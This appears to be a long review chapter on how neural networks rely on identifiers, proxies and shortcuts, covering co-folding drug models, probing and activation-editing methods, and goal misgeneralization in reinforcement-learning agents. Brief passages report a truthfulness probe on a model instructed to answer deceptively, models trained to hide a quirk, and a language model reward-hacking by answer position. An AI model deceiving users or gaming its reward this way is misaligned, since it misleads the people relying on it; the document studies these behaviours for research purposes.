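The two findings probably differ because they measure different kinds of novelty. The Mac1 test paired new molecules with a familiar protein, which is called a cold-drug test in the terms used for drug–target splits. The team had already collected up to 326 structures of Mac1 with other molecules, and these were public before the developers stopped collecting training data. A model that has learned the Mac1 pocket, and which kinds of chemical group tend to sit where in it, can place a new molecule well without being able to calculate what would happen if the pocket changed.

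The errors fit this account. Some of the molecules force the protein into a different shape. AlphaFold 3 predicted 4 of the 19 backbone twists and none of the 20 loop openings, and it predicted 8 twists that did not occur. It mostly placed molecules in a pocket of the usual shape, which was accurate because the pocket usually has that shape.

The two tests also measure different things. A structure of a molecule bound to Mac1 exists only if the molecule binds, so every molecule in that test set binds. A model that always assumes binding loses no points on this test and only has to predict where the molecule goes. The altered CDK2 pockets test whether the model makes that assumption. A model can therefore score well on one test and poorly on the other, and neither score predicts the other.

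The Mac1 team also tested whether the models could tell binders from non-binders. For each of three other proteins, they used hundreds of molecules that docking had selected and laboratories had then tested. AlphaFold 3's confidence separated binders from non-binders less well than the docking scores did. Boltz-2, which has a separate component for predicting binding strength, did better than AlphaFold 3. A chemist can therefore use these models to get a useful picture of how a known binder sits in the pocket, but needs a physical simulation or a laboratory test to find out whether a mutation there will stop a drug from working.

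## Measuring identity inside the network

Changing the input shows what a model's answer depends on, but not where in the network the identifier or the mechanism takes effect. To find out, researchers read the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and then edit them. Reading them is the simpler step, but it is easy to overinterpret the results.

### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers run a finished network on many examples and save its activations at one layer. Each example gives a vector *h*, often with a thousand or more numbers, and the researchers supply a label for the property they are looking for. They then fit a small classifier that predicts the label from *h*, while the network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes

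softmax(*A·h* + *b*),

where training adjusts the weights *A* and *b*, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The researchers test the probe on activations from other examples and usually repeat the process for each layer.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained a linear probe on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. The probe was right for 97.2% of words, so a weighted sum of ELMo's activations is enough to recover the tag. The score doesn't show that ELMo uses the tag, or even that ELMo computes it. Many words nearly always have the same tag, so the probe, which is also a learned model, can do well as a lookup that recognises the word and returns the tag it had in training.

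### Control tasks

To measure how much of a probe's score could come from memorizing words, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. They call this a *control task*. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing the tag for each word. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

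Suppose a probe predicts from a drug model's activations whether each drug is active, and the training and test data contain the same 200 drugs. For the control task, researchers toss a coin for each drug and use the result to label all of that drug's activations. If the probe scores 90% on the real labels and 86% on the coin tosses, its selectivity is 4 points, and recognising drugs could account for nearly all of its success. A second probe that scores 88% and 58% has a selectivity of 30 points, so it is better evidence that the activations encode something about activity, despite its lower accuracy.

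Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast in ELMo. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may exist only because the word itself is easier to identify there.

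Later researchers disputed the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in a control task. The control task is therefore a poor match for the real one, because pure memorisation is the best way to solve it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that looked highly selective by other tests still scored 74.48% on random tags, and the paper questions the assumption that such a score comes from the probe alone. These are good reasons not to treat selectivity as a precise measure of a probe's quality. Low selectivity is still a useful warning about identifiers, because it shows that the probe could have scored highly by recognising words.

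Researchers now adapt the control to the identifier they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, so that only position could help predict the labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for another.

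### Holding out entities from the probe

Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, probed speech networks for each speaker's gender, age, dialect and other group traits. Their first probes did far better on speakers from the training set than on new ones, because they had partly learned which group each individual belonged to. Probes identified one speaker among more than 1,000 almost perfectly, and gender was the only group trait they identified with similar accuracy. To stop the probes from relying on individuals, the researchers trained a compression of the activations to five numbers from which a second classifier could not identify the speaker.

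A subtler case arose in a 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The researchers ran it on about 4,000 artificial records of login sessions and trained a probe to tell which of six states a session was in, such as logged in or locked after three failed attempts. The records never stated the session's state, but the probe was right 88.6% of the time on sessions that weren't in its training data. The researchers then trained another probe on meaningless labels that depended only on a record's phrasing, and found that part of the high scores in early layers came from memorised templates. They switched to layer 18, although layer 4 gave the best accuracy.

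The probe also often confused two failures with a locked account, with 79 to 93% confidence. When the researchers trained two new probes on separate halves of the data, the two agreed on only 34% of these errors, so the activations probably contained no stable count. A probe's confident mistake is therefore poor evidence that the model holds a mistaken belief, such as a wrong count.

An entity-disjoint split at the right level works for probes as it does for the networks themselves. Holding out sessions was not enough here because the sessions shared templates, so a stricter test would hold out whole templates. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) keeps each speaker's recordings on one side of the split and adds a control with shuffled labels. Separating speakers matters because speech-emotion models in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lost between 6.9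 and 63.1 points of accuracy on new speakers. The held-out data must also vary in the right way. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose target in training was always a red mug. A probe for the target's position could just track the mug, and testing on more recordings with the same mug would not reveal the error.

### Removing and swapping representations

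To test whether a model uses what a probe can read, researchers edit the activations and let the network finish its computation. The simplest edit removes the direction *w* that a linear probe reads:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w·h* / *w·w*) *w*.

One edit removes the direction that a probe reads, so the probe gives the same reading for every input. If this doesn't change the model's output, the model may not have depended on that direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with this test. Another edit, *activation patching*, runs the network on two inputs and copies part of the activations from one run into the other. A third blocks attention, which lets each token in a transformer use the activations of other tokens.

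To tell whether a network is using a lookup or a rule, researchers need to edit its representations of the identifier and the mechanism separately and see which edit changes the answer. Khan, P and Shaik (2026) did this in *Deneb-Vritra* for Laya, a network that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. For example, the text might be a customer's message and the options might be departments, each with a name such as "billing" and a one-sentence description. A marker token precedes each option in the input, and Laya computes the option's score from that marker. The name is the identifier, and the description states the rule that should decide the answer.

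The researchers paired every name with another option's description and counted how often Laya chose the option with the right name and the wrong description. They then blocked attention from each marker to its option's name, or to its description, in layers 14 to 17 of 28 (counting from zero). The table gives the percentage of 320 questions on which Laya chose the option with the right name.

| Version of Laya | Nothing blocked | Name blocked | Description blocked |
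|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 54.1 | 28.1 | 63.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 66.9 | 16.2 | 86.2 |
| Fine-tuned with altered names | 11.2 | 4.7 | 55.9 |

In the fine-tuned version, blocking attention to the name removed most of the errors, and blocking attention to the description added more. Blocking attention to the question, the text or the other options changed the error rate by at most 5.9 points. With the names back in their proper places, the model was right 90.0% of the time with the names blocked and 90.3% without blocking. An ordinary accuracy test therefore could not have shown whether Laya was using the name or the description.

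Patching pointed to the same layers. Khan and colleagues copied the markers' activations from a run with correct names into a run with moved names. This had almost no effect before layer 13 but restored 70 to 90% of the lost margin at layer 16. Patching the name tokens instead worked well up to layer 15, then less and less, because the markers' activations already encoded the wrong names.

A probe could identify the name at each marker with at least 90% accuracy from the first layer. Yet blocking the names in the first eight layers changed the error rate by no more than 0.6 points, so the name was readable long before it affected the decision. The researchers had expected the early layers to matter, and 9 of the 12 predictions they wrote down in advance were wrong.

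The version in the last row of the table had also trained on questions with altered names, and it rarely followed a misplaced name. But when the researchers blocked the descriptions, it did so on more than half of the questions. Training had left the path from name to answer in place and added a stronger path from the description. This mixture of lookup and rule can pass a renaming test. On the full set of 951 questions, training with neutral names alone left the rate of following misplaced names at 51.6%, while training with names moved to the wrong descriptions reduced it to 6.8%.

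Khan and colleagues also tried removing the direction that their probe used for the correct name, and nothing changed. They draw no conclusion from this, because the edit moved the scores even less than removing a random direction did. A removal test can show no effect because the model doesn't use the information or because the edit was too weak, and researchers can distinguish these only by comparing the edit with others. The study also used only synthetic questions and one type of network, and any such edit creates activations that the network never produced in training.

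### Readable variables with little effect

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, instructed to answer deceptively. They applied a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to each. The two top-16 lists shared only 2 features.

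Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output much more than removing the shared ones. The probe therefore picked up some features that affected the answer, but much of what it picked up had little influence. Removing the shared features mostly changed "true" to "false" whether or not "false" was correct, so those features did not simply control whether the model answered honestly.

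The gap appears in much simpler networks too. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* describes a network with 599,296 weights that adds three-digit numbers. Probes recovered the digits of the answer perfectly. The experimenter then swapped activations between sums to find the parts responsible, and tested the parts that seemed responsible on new sums. Some passed, but others that had looked convincing on the first examples failed.

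### Internal tags for entities

Many tasks require a model to represent identity, so doing so is not a fault in itself. If a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, a model must keep track of which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that language models do this with internal tags called binding IDs. Alice and France share one tag, and Bob and Thailand share another. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

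They proposed that the activation for an attribute is a sum,

Γ(*a*, *k*) = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*),

where *f*(*a*) represents the attribute, such as France, and *b*(*k*) is the tag for position *k* in the list of pairs. The activations for people have the same form. If this is right, exchanging the tags *b*(0) and *b*(1) between the two countries should make the model attach each person to the wrong one. In LLaMA 30B, accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 0.99 to 0.00 after this swap. Swapping the tags of the people had the same effect, and swapping both sets together restored accuracy to 0.97, because the tags matched again. Adding random vectors instead left it at about 0.98.

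Unlike the identifiers in a lookup, these tags don't record who Bob is or what training associated with him, so they work equally well for a person the model has never encountered. They are part of a general rule for retrieving facts from the text. If developers erased all identity information from a model's activations, they would destroy this ability along with any lookup.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, but also a question-answering task that a model solved in another way. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which tested nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks, complicates the account further. Retrieval by position worked well for entities near the start or end of a text but became unreliable for those in the middle. The models also used a lexical mechanism, which finds an entity through the word paired with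 it, and a reflexive one, which uses a direct pointer to the entity.

### What a variable does

Researchers can also probe for the mechanism. In program code, a variable's name is an identifier and its behaviour is part of the mechanism. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) used an existing list of eleven variable roles. A "gatherer" accumulates values, like a running total, while a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far. In the invented function that averages prices, changing "total + price" to "max(total, price)" turns the variable "total" from a gatherer into a most-wanted holder.

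Linear probes on five language models distinguished variables that had a given role from similar ones that lacked it, with an AUC of about 0.91. Giving the variables neutral names lowered the AUC by at most 1.7 points, so the probes depended little on the names. When the researchers edited the code to remove the role, the probes ranked the original above the edited version in 81 to 88% of pairs, but still classed 68 to 71% of the edited variables as having the role. The probes often responded too weakly to the edit, much as the co-folding models did to altered chemistry.

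It is less clear that the models use these representations when they write code. Removing role-related features from Gemma 3 12B eliminated the role in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those 131 programs also passed their tests. Passing matters because an edit that breaks a program will usually remove the role as well. Across three models, removing the features produced passing programs without the role 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more often than random edits did, but the uncertainty intervals all included zero.

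### Neurons that respond to a shortcut

If an unwanted cue had its own neurons, developers could delete them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, tested this on skin-cancer images. Nearly half of the benign images, but none of the malignant ones, contained a coloured calibration patch. The patch is a shortcut that doesn't identify an entity, but the method would suit an identifier with a visible location, such as a hospital's metal token on an X-ray.

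They gave each neuron a *spurious score*. For each image, a heat map shows which areas the neuron responds to most, and the score is the average, over many images, of

(area of the neuron's focus that lies on the patch) / (total area of the neuron's focus).

A score of 0.8 means four-fifths of a neuron's focus falls on the patch. In ResNet18, a standard image network, scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. When the researchers pasted patches onto malignant images, the network recognised only 37% of them as malignant. Deleting the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised this to 40%.

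Retraining only the final layer, on data balanced between the groups, raised it to 71%. The average spurious score of the neurons still in use only fell from 0.40 to 0.39. The network still represented the patch but relied on it less when combining its neurons. In another experiment, the researchers pruned the connections that seemed to encode the patch, and accuracy on malignant images *without* a patch fell from 57% to 49%. Some connections evidently served both the shortcut and the diagnosis. In vision transformers, the researchers could not find a clear set of patch neurons, although retraining the final layer worked there too. A high spurious score therefore shows where a neuron responds, but does not reliably predict the effect of removing it.

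### Predicting behaviour from activations

If tools that read a model's activations reveal why it behaves as it does, they should help someone predict what it will do when the prompt changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, a project with Anthropic. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most from real conversations. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses, then runs 5 to 15 experiments that edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate AI judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

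In one renaming test, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called "randomNum(max, min)", which returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2. The model misstated the range, for example as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In other runs, it could also call one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists their active features.

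None of the tools helped the predictor. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed its AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same with a second target model and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The tools did change individual predictions, but they made them worse about as often as better. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

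The test covered only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and other edits because these would come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast. The result is therefore not evidence against the interventions used on Laya or on binding IDs. It is also not known how well a perfect tool could have done, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide a quirk, where the quirk showed up as a concept absent from the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause was usually visible in the prompt, but the predictor lacked evidence that the model had acted on it.

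In a summary published by Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of CHIVE's behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes. Anthropic's published safety assessments use these tools on more complex behaviour, which may leave clearer signs in the activations but often can't be checked by experiment. The researchers still consider the tools valuable there, but advise treating any causal claim based on them as suggestive and ideally confirming it by changing the prompt or the activations.

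## Reinforcement learning agents that pursue a place or a companion object

The models described so far make predictions, whereas in *reinforcement learning* a network learns to control an agent in a game or simulation. The designers reward certain outcomes, and training adjusts the network's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Even a perfectly specified reward can leave the agent with several ways to earn it. If the cheese in a maze is always in the top-right corner, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn the same reward. If the cheese always sits on a dish, "go to the dish" earns it too. A place such as the corner, or a companion object such as the dish, can therefore become a proxy goal.

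### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

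The training levels had many different layouts, but the coin was at the right-hand end in all of them, so this variety did not help. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

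Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with the cheese placed in a region around the top-right corner. The agents relied on location as a proxy for the cheese unless that region was quite large. In another maze, they rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to pursue the colour more than the shape.

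A proxy can also be a means to the reward. In a game of keys and chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

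These agents have an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, whose estimates of future reward help train the actor. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. An actor that sought what the critic valued would have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor had learned to move in a direction rather than to reach the place the critic valued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which still uses the moved coin to illustrate goal misgeneralization, describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, but the wall experiment suggests that "move right" is a better description.

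Place proxies also occur outside games. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to pursue the answer's position.

### When a proxy is good enough for training

Langosco and colleagues did not test shares of moved coins between zero and 2%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how small the share can get before the agent learns the proxy, first in theory and then by experiment.

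In their theory, a *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and its *return* is the total reward the agent earns in a level, with later rewards counting for less. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible return for the intended goal. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are *C*-distinguishing for some value of *C*.

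Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so suppose that it accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, at least one acceptable policy

- is the best possible policy for the proxy goal in deployment, and
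- falls more than β·*C* short of the best return for the intended goal there.

The proof constructs such a policy by having the agent pursue the proxy in every level. The agent loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance.

For example, suppose α = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and the best possible return is 0.9 in every maze. An agent that always goes to the corner earns 0.9 in 99% of the training mazes and nothing in the rest. Its average is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, which is 0.009 below the best, so training can accept it. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the same agent earns nothing.

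The theorem shows only that an acceptable policy of this kind exists. A cheese-seeking policy is also acceptable, and the theorem does not predict which one a network will learn. That depends on the network, the training method and how easy each goal is to learn, much as networks in Scimeca and colleagues' image experiments learned to use colour rather than shape.

### Minimax regret

The corner-seeking agent does well in training because its failures are rare, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a training objective under which their rarity does not matter. The *regret* of a policy π in a level θ is

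*G*(π, θ) = (best possible return in θ) − (return of π in θ).

*Minimax regret* training is meant to find the policy with the smallest regret on the worst mix of levels. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on them. In the example, the corner-seeking agent's average regret is 0.009 under the fixed mix of mazes. An adversary can raise it to 0.9 by showing the agent only mazes with the cheese outside the corner. The agent can then improve only by learning to find the cheese.

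Any policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels (Theorem 2). The proof assumes that the policy sees the whole level. Some policy can then act optimally in every level, so the minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the deployment mix. If the agent sees only part of the level, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

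The guarantee also requires that the adversary can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Designers who overlooked such levels may also have specified the wrong reward for them.

An adversary that picks training levels to minimise the agent's reward can choose mazes with the cheese walled off, where no policy gets any reward and the agent learns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with such an adversary, about 80% of its stored corner mazes were unsolvable for most training mixes, and the agents performed badly even in ordinary levels. An adversary that maximises regret is not rewarded for picking unsolvable mazes, because they have zero regret.

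### Thresholds in three grid worlds

The researchers built three environments on 13-by-13 grids with randomly placed walls. They varied α from 0.001% to 10% and also tested 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column of the table shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels standard training needed for the agent to learn the intended goal.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
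|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese placed at random | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | 10% |

Below these thresholds, the agents still performed well in ordinary levels, but in the distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

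The thresholds depend on the set-up. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. The researchers included the dish's grid six times and the cheese's only once, to make the dish easier to learn. With a single grid for the dish, standard training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Longer training also helped when 0.1% of levels in the dish environment were distinguishing, and the agent gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, because longer training should reduce ε. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

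The regret-based methods keep a store of high-regret levels and train the agent on them. PLR can only reuse levels already drawn from the training distribution, while ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the corner environment, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of training levels were distinguishing levels, whereas standard training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000.

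The main version of ACCEL could copy and vary distinguishing levels but could not create the first one, so it failed when training included none. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even then. Designers would therefore need to know which kinds of edits to allow, but they would not need to identify the proxy in advance.

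The methods also need good estimates of regret. For keys and chests, the researchers computed exact values by checking 21,600 possible orders of collection per level, which would be impractical for most real tasks. The alternative was to estimate the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent had ever achieved there. Suppose the agent opens one chest in a level where it could open three, and it has never opened more than one. Ignoring the discount for delay, its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing that level. Because chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, the agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse on keys and chests than standard training.

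### Why a value function may recognise the level

An agent can also learn to recognise individual levels because doing so can help its critic predict the reward still to come. This prediction, called the *value function*, may depend on facts that don't matter for the next move.

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from the game Ninja. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of objects, one on a black background and the other on a blue one. The best first move in both is to the right, but a standard agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. If each step of delay reduces the 10-point reward by 1%, the two starting positions are worth 7.9 and 6.1 points. Only part of each level is visible at the start, so the background is the only clue to its length. To predict both values correctly, the critic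 has to identify the level from its background and memorise its length.

In many agents, the actor and critic share most of their layers. The actor therefore has access to the features the critic uses to recognise levels, and may come to depend on them. An actor that has learned to jump at a certain point against a black background will have trouble in a new level with the same background.

Raileanu and Fergus trained agents whose actor and critic shared layers on between 200 and 10,000 levels. With more levels, the agents predicted value less accurately but scored higher on new levels. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because more levels could have both effects independently. Raileanu and Fergus then gave the actor and critic separate networks. Earlier attempts at this had failed because the actor no longer learned useful features from the critic's task, so they trained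 the actor to also predict the *advantage* of each action. The advantage is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour, and it depends less on how many steps remain than the value does.

On a scale where a standard agent scores 100, this system scored 162 on new levels across 16 games, compared with 152 for the strongest competitor. The competitor did better on the training levels, with 145 against 131. In tests on four of the games, a version whose actor predicted the value instead of the advantage did worse on new levels, even though its critic was still separate. This is better evidence that learning to predict values can harm the actor's generalisation.

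Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured level identity inside the networks. Compared with shared layers, separate networks had 20% less information about the level in the actor and 35% more in the critic. They also proved that the difference between an agent's average return on its training levels and on all levels of the same kind is at most

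*D*·√(2*I*/*L*),

where *D* is the range of possible returns, *L* is the number of training levels and *I* is the information that the actor's features carry about which level it is in. If the features identify each of 200 equally common levels perfectly, *I* is ln 200, or about 5.3, and the limit is 0.23*D*. With 10,000 levels it is 0.04*D*, even if the features still identify every level. This is an upper limit, so the actual difference may be much smaller.

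Some information about the level is unavoidable. In one of Garcin and colleagues' examples, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line, and some levels have more defective parts than others, so even knowing whether to accept or reject the current part gives some information about the level. Value prediction can also help the actor when it learns from large and varied batches of experience, because these make it more likely to learn features that hold across levels.

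The formula applies only when the new levels come from the same source as the training levels, so it doesn't cover a moved coin. An agent that goes to the top-right corner needs no information about which maze it is in, so its *I* could be zero and it would still miss cheese placed elsewhere. Adding thousands of mazes with the cheese in the corner makes it harder to memorise individual mazes, but going to the corner still reaches the cheese in all of them.

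### Cheese and corner in one network

An agent that goes to the corner may also have learned about the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a maze network from Langosco and colleagues' work. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. They tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separated at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and in many of the others it went to the corner.

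A simple statistical model correctly predicted the network's choice in 82.4% of mazes using only three distances: from the corner to the cheese, and from the fork to the cheese both along the path and in a straight line. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%. For paths of the same length, the network was more likely to go for the cheese when it was closer in a straight line.

The researchers then looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 *channels* in a layer about halfway through were active at the cheese's position. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the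 move mainly, though not only, through the cheese's position.

Setting a single activation in one of these channels to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, as if there were cheese there. But the agent sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and it was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

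Training had taught the maze network to go both to the corner and to the cheese, and the layout of the maze affected which tendency prevailed. Testing it in a single maze could therefore have suggested that it had learned only one of them. This mixture resembles the one of lookup and rule in Khan and colleagues' question-answering network.

### The useless key

Language models can also pursue an object that usually accompanies success, even when nobody has rewarded them for doing so in that task. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. In some grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It succeeded in all 100 runs.

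The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest path were towards the key, though some would be by chance. In a more informative test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference would have done so in about half. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key, but this difference could be chance because there were only about 100 runs of each kind.

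The model showed no sign of preferring particular places. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress, perhaps from text about games, and that the prompt's instruction did not fully override this association. They didn't test this explanation, and the study covers only one model. The key's effect was also weak, since the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs in the grid with the useless key and no door.

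### A pursued goal or a fixed route

"Goal" may seem too strong a word for this behavior, because an agent that has always found cheese in the corner may just have a habit of taking certain turns. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about what the agent will do if the maze changes.

| Change to the maze | Fixed route | Goal of reaching the corner | Goal of reaching the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
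| New starting square | Gets lost, unless it happens on the old route | Finds a way to the corner | Finds a way to the cheese |
| Usual corridor blocked | Gets stuck | Takes a detour to the corner | Takes a detour to the cheese |
| Cheese moved | Takes the old route | Goes to the corner | Goes to the new place |

Moving the cheese does not show whether an agent is following a fixed route or seeking the corner, so a test must also change the starting square or block the path. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable a path would be for an agent heading for some square with how probable it would be for a "device", which reacts in a fixed way to whatever is directly in front of it. For paths that led from random starting squares to the goal's old position, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. For paths that wandered at random until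 they met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The researchers generated both kinds of path with simple programs, so the result shows that the test can work, but not that it would classify a trained network correctly. They note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

By this standard, the word "goal" suits the maze agents better than the CoinRun agent. Each maze has different corridors, so reaching the corner requires a new route. In CoinRun, a tendency to move right and avoid obstacles would explain nearly everything the agent did, including passing through the wall.

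Consistent choices between objects are another sign of a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Some learned to reach one object, and others learned one and then another. The researchers then offered each agent every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had never appeared in training. They gave each object a score *s* and assumed that an agent chooses A over B with probability

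1 / (1 + e^(*s*(B) − *s*(A))).

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly stable rankings of the objects, although nothing in training required this. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues found the reverse with the yellow gem, so it is hard to predict which feature of an object an agent will pursue.

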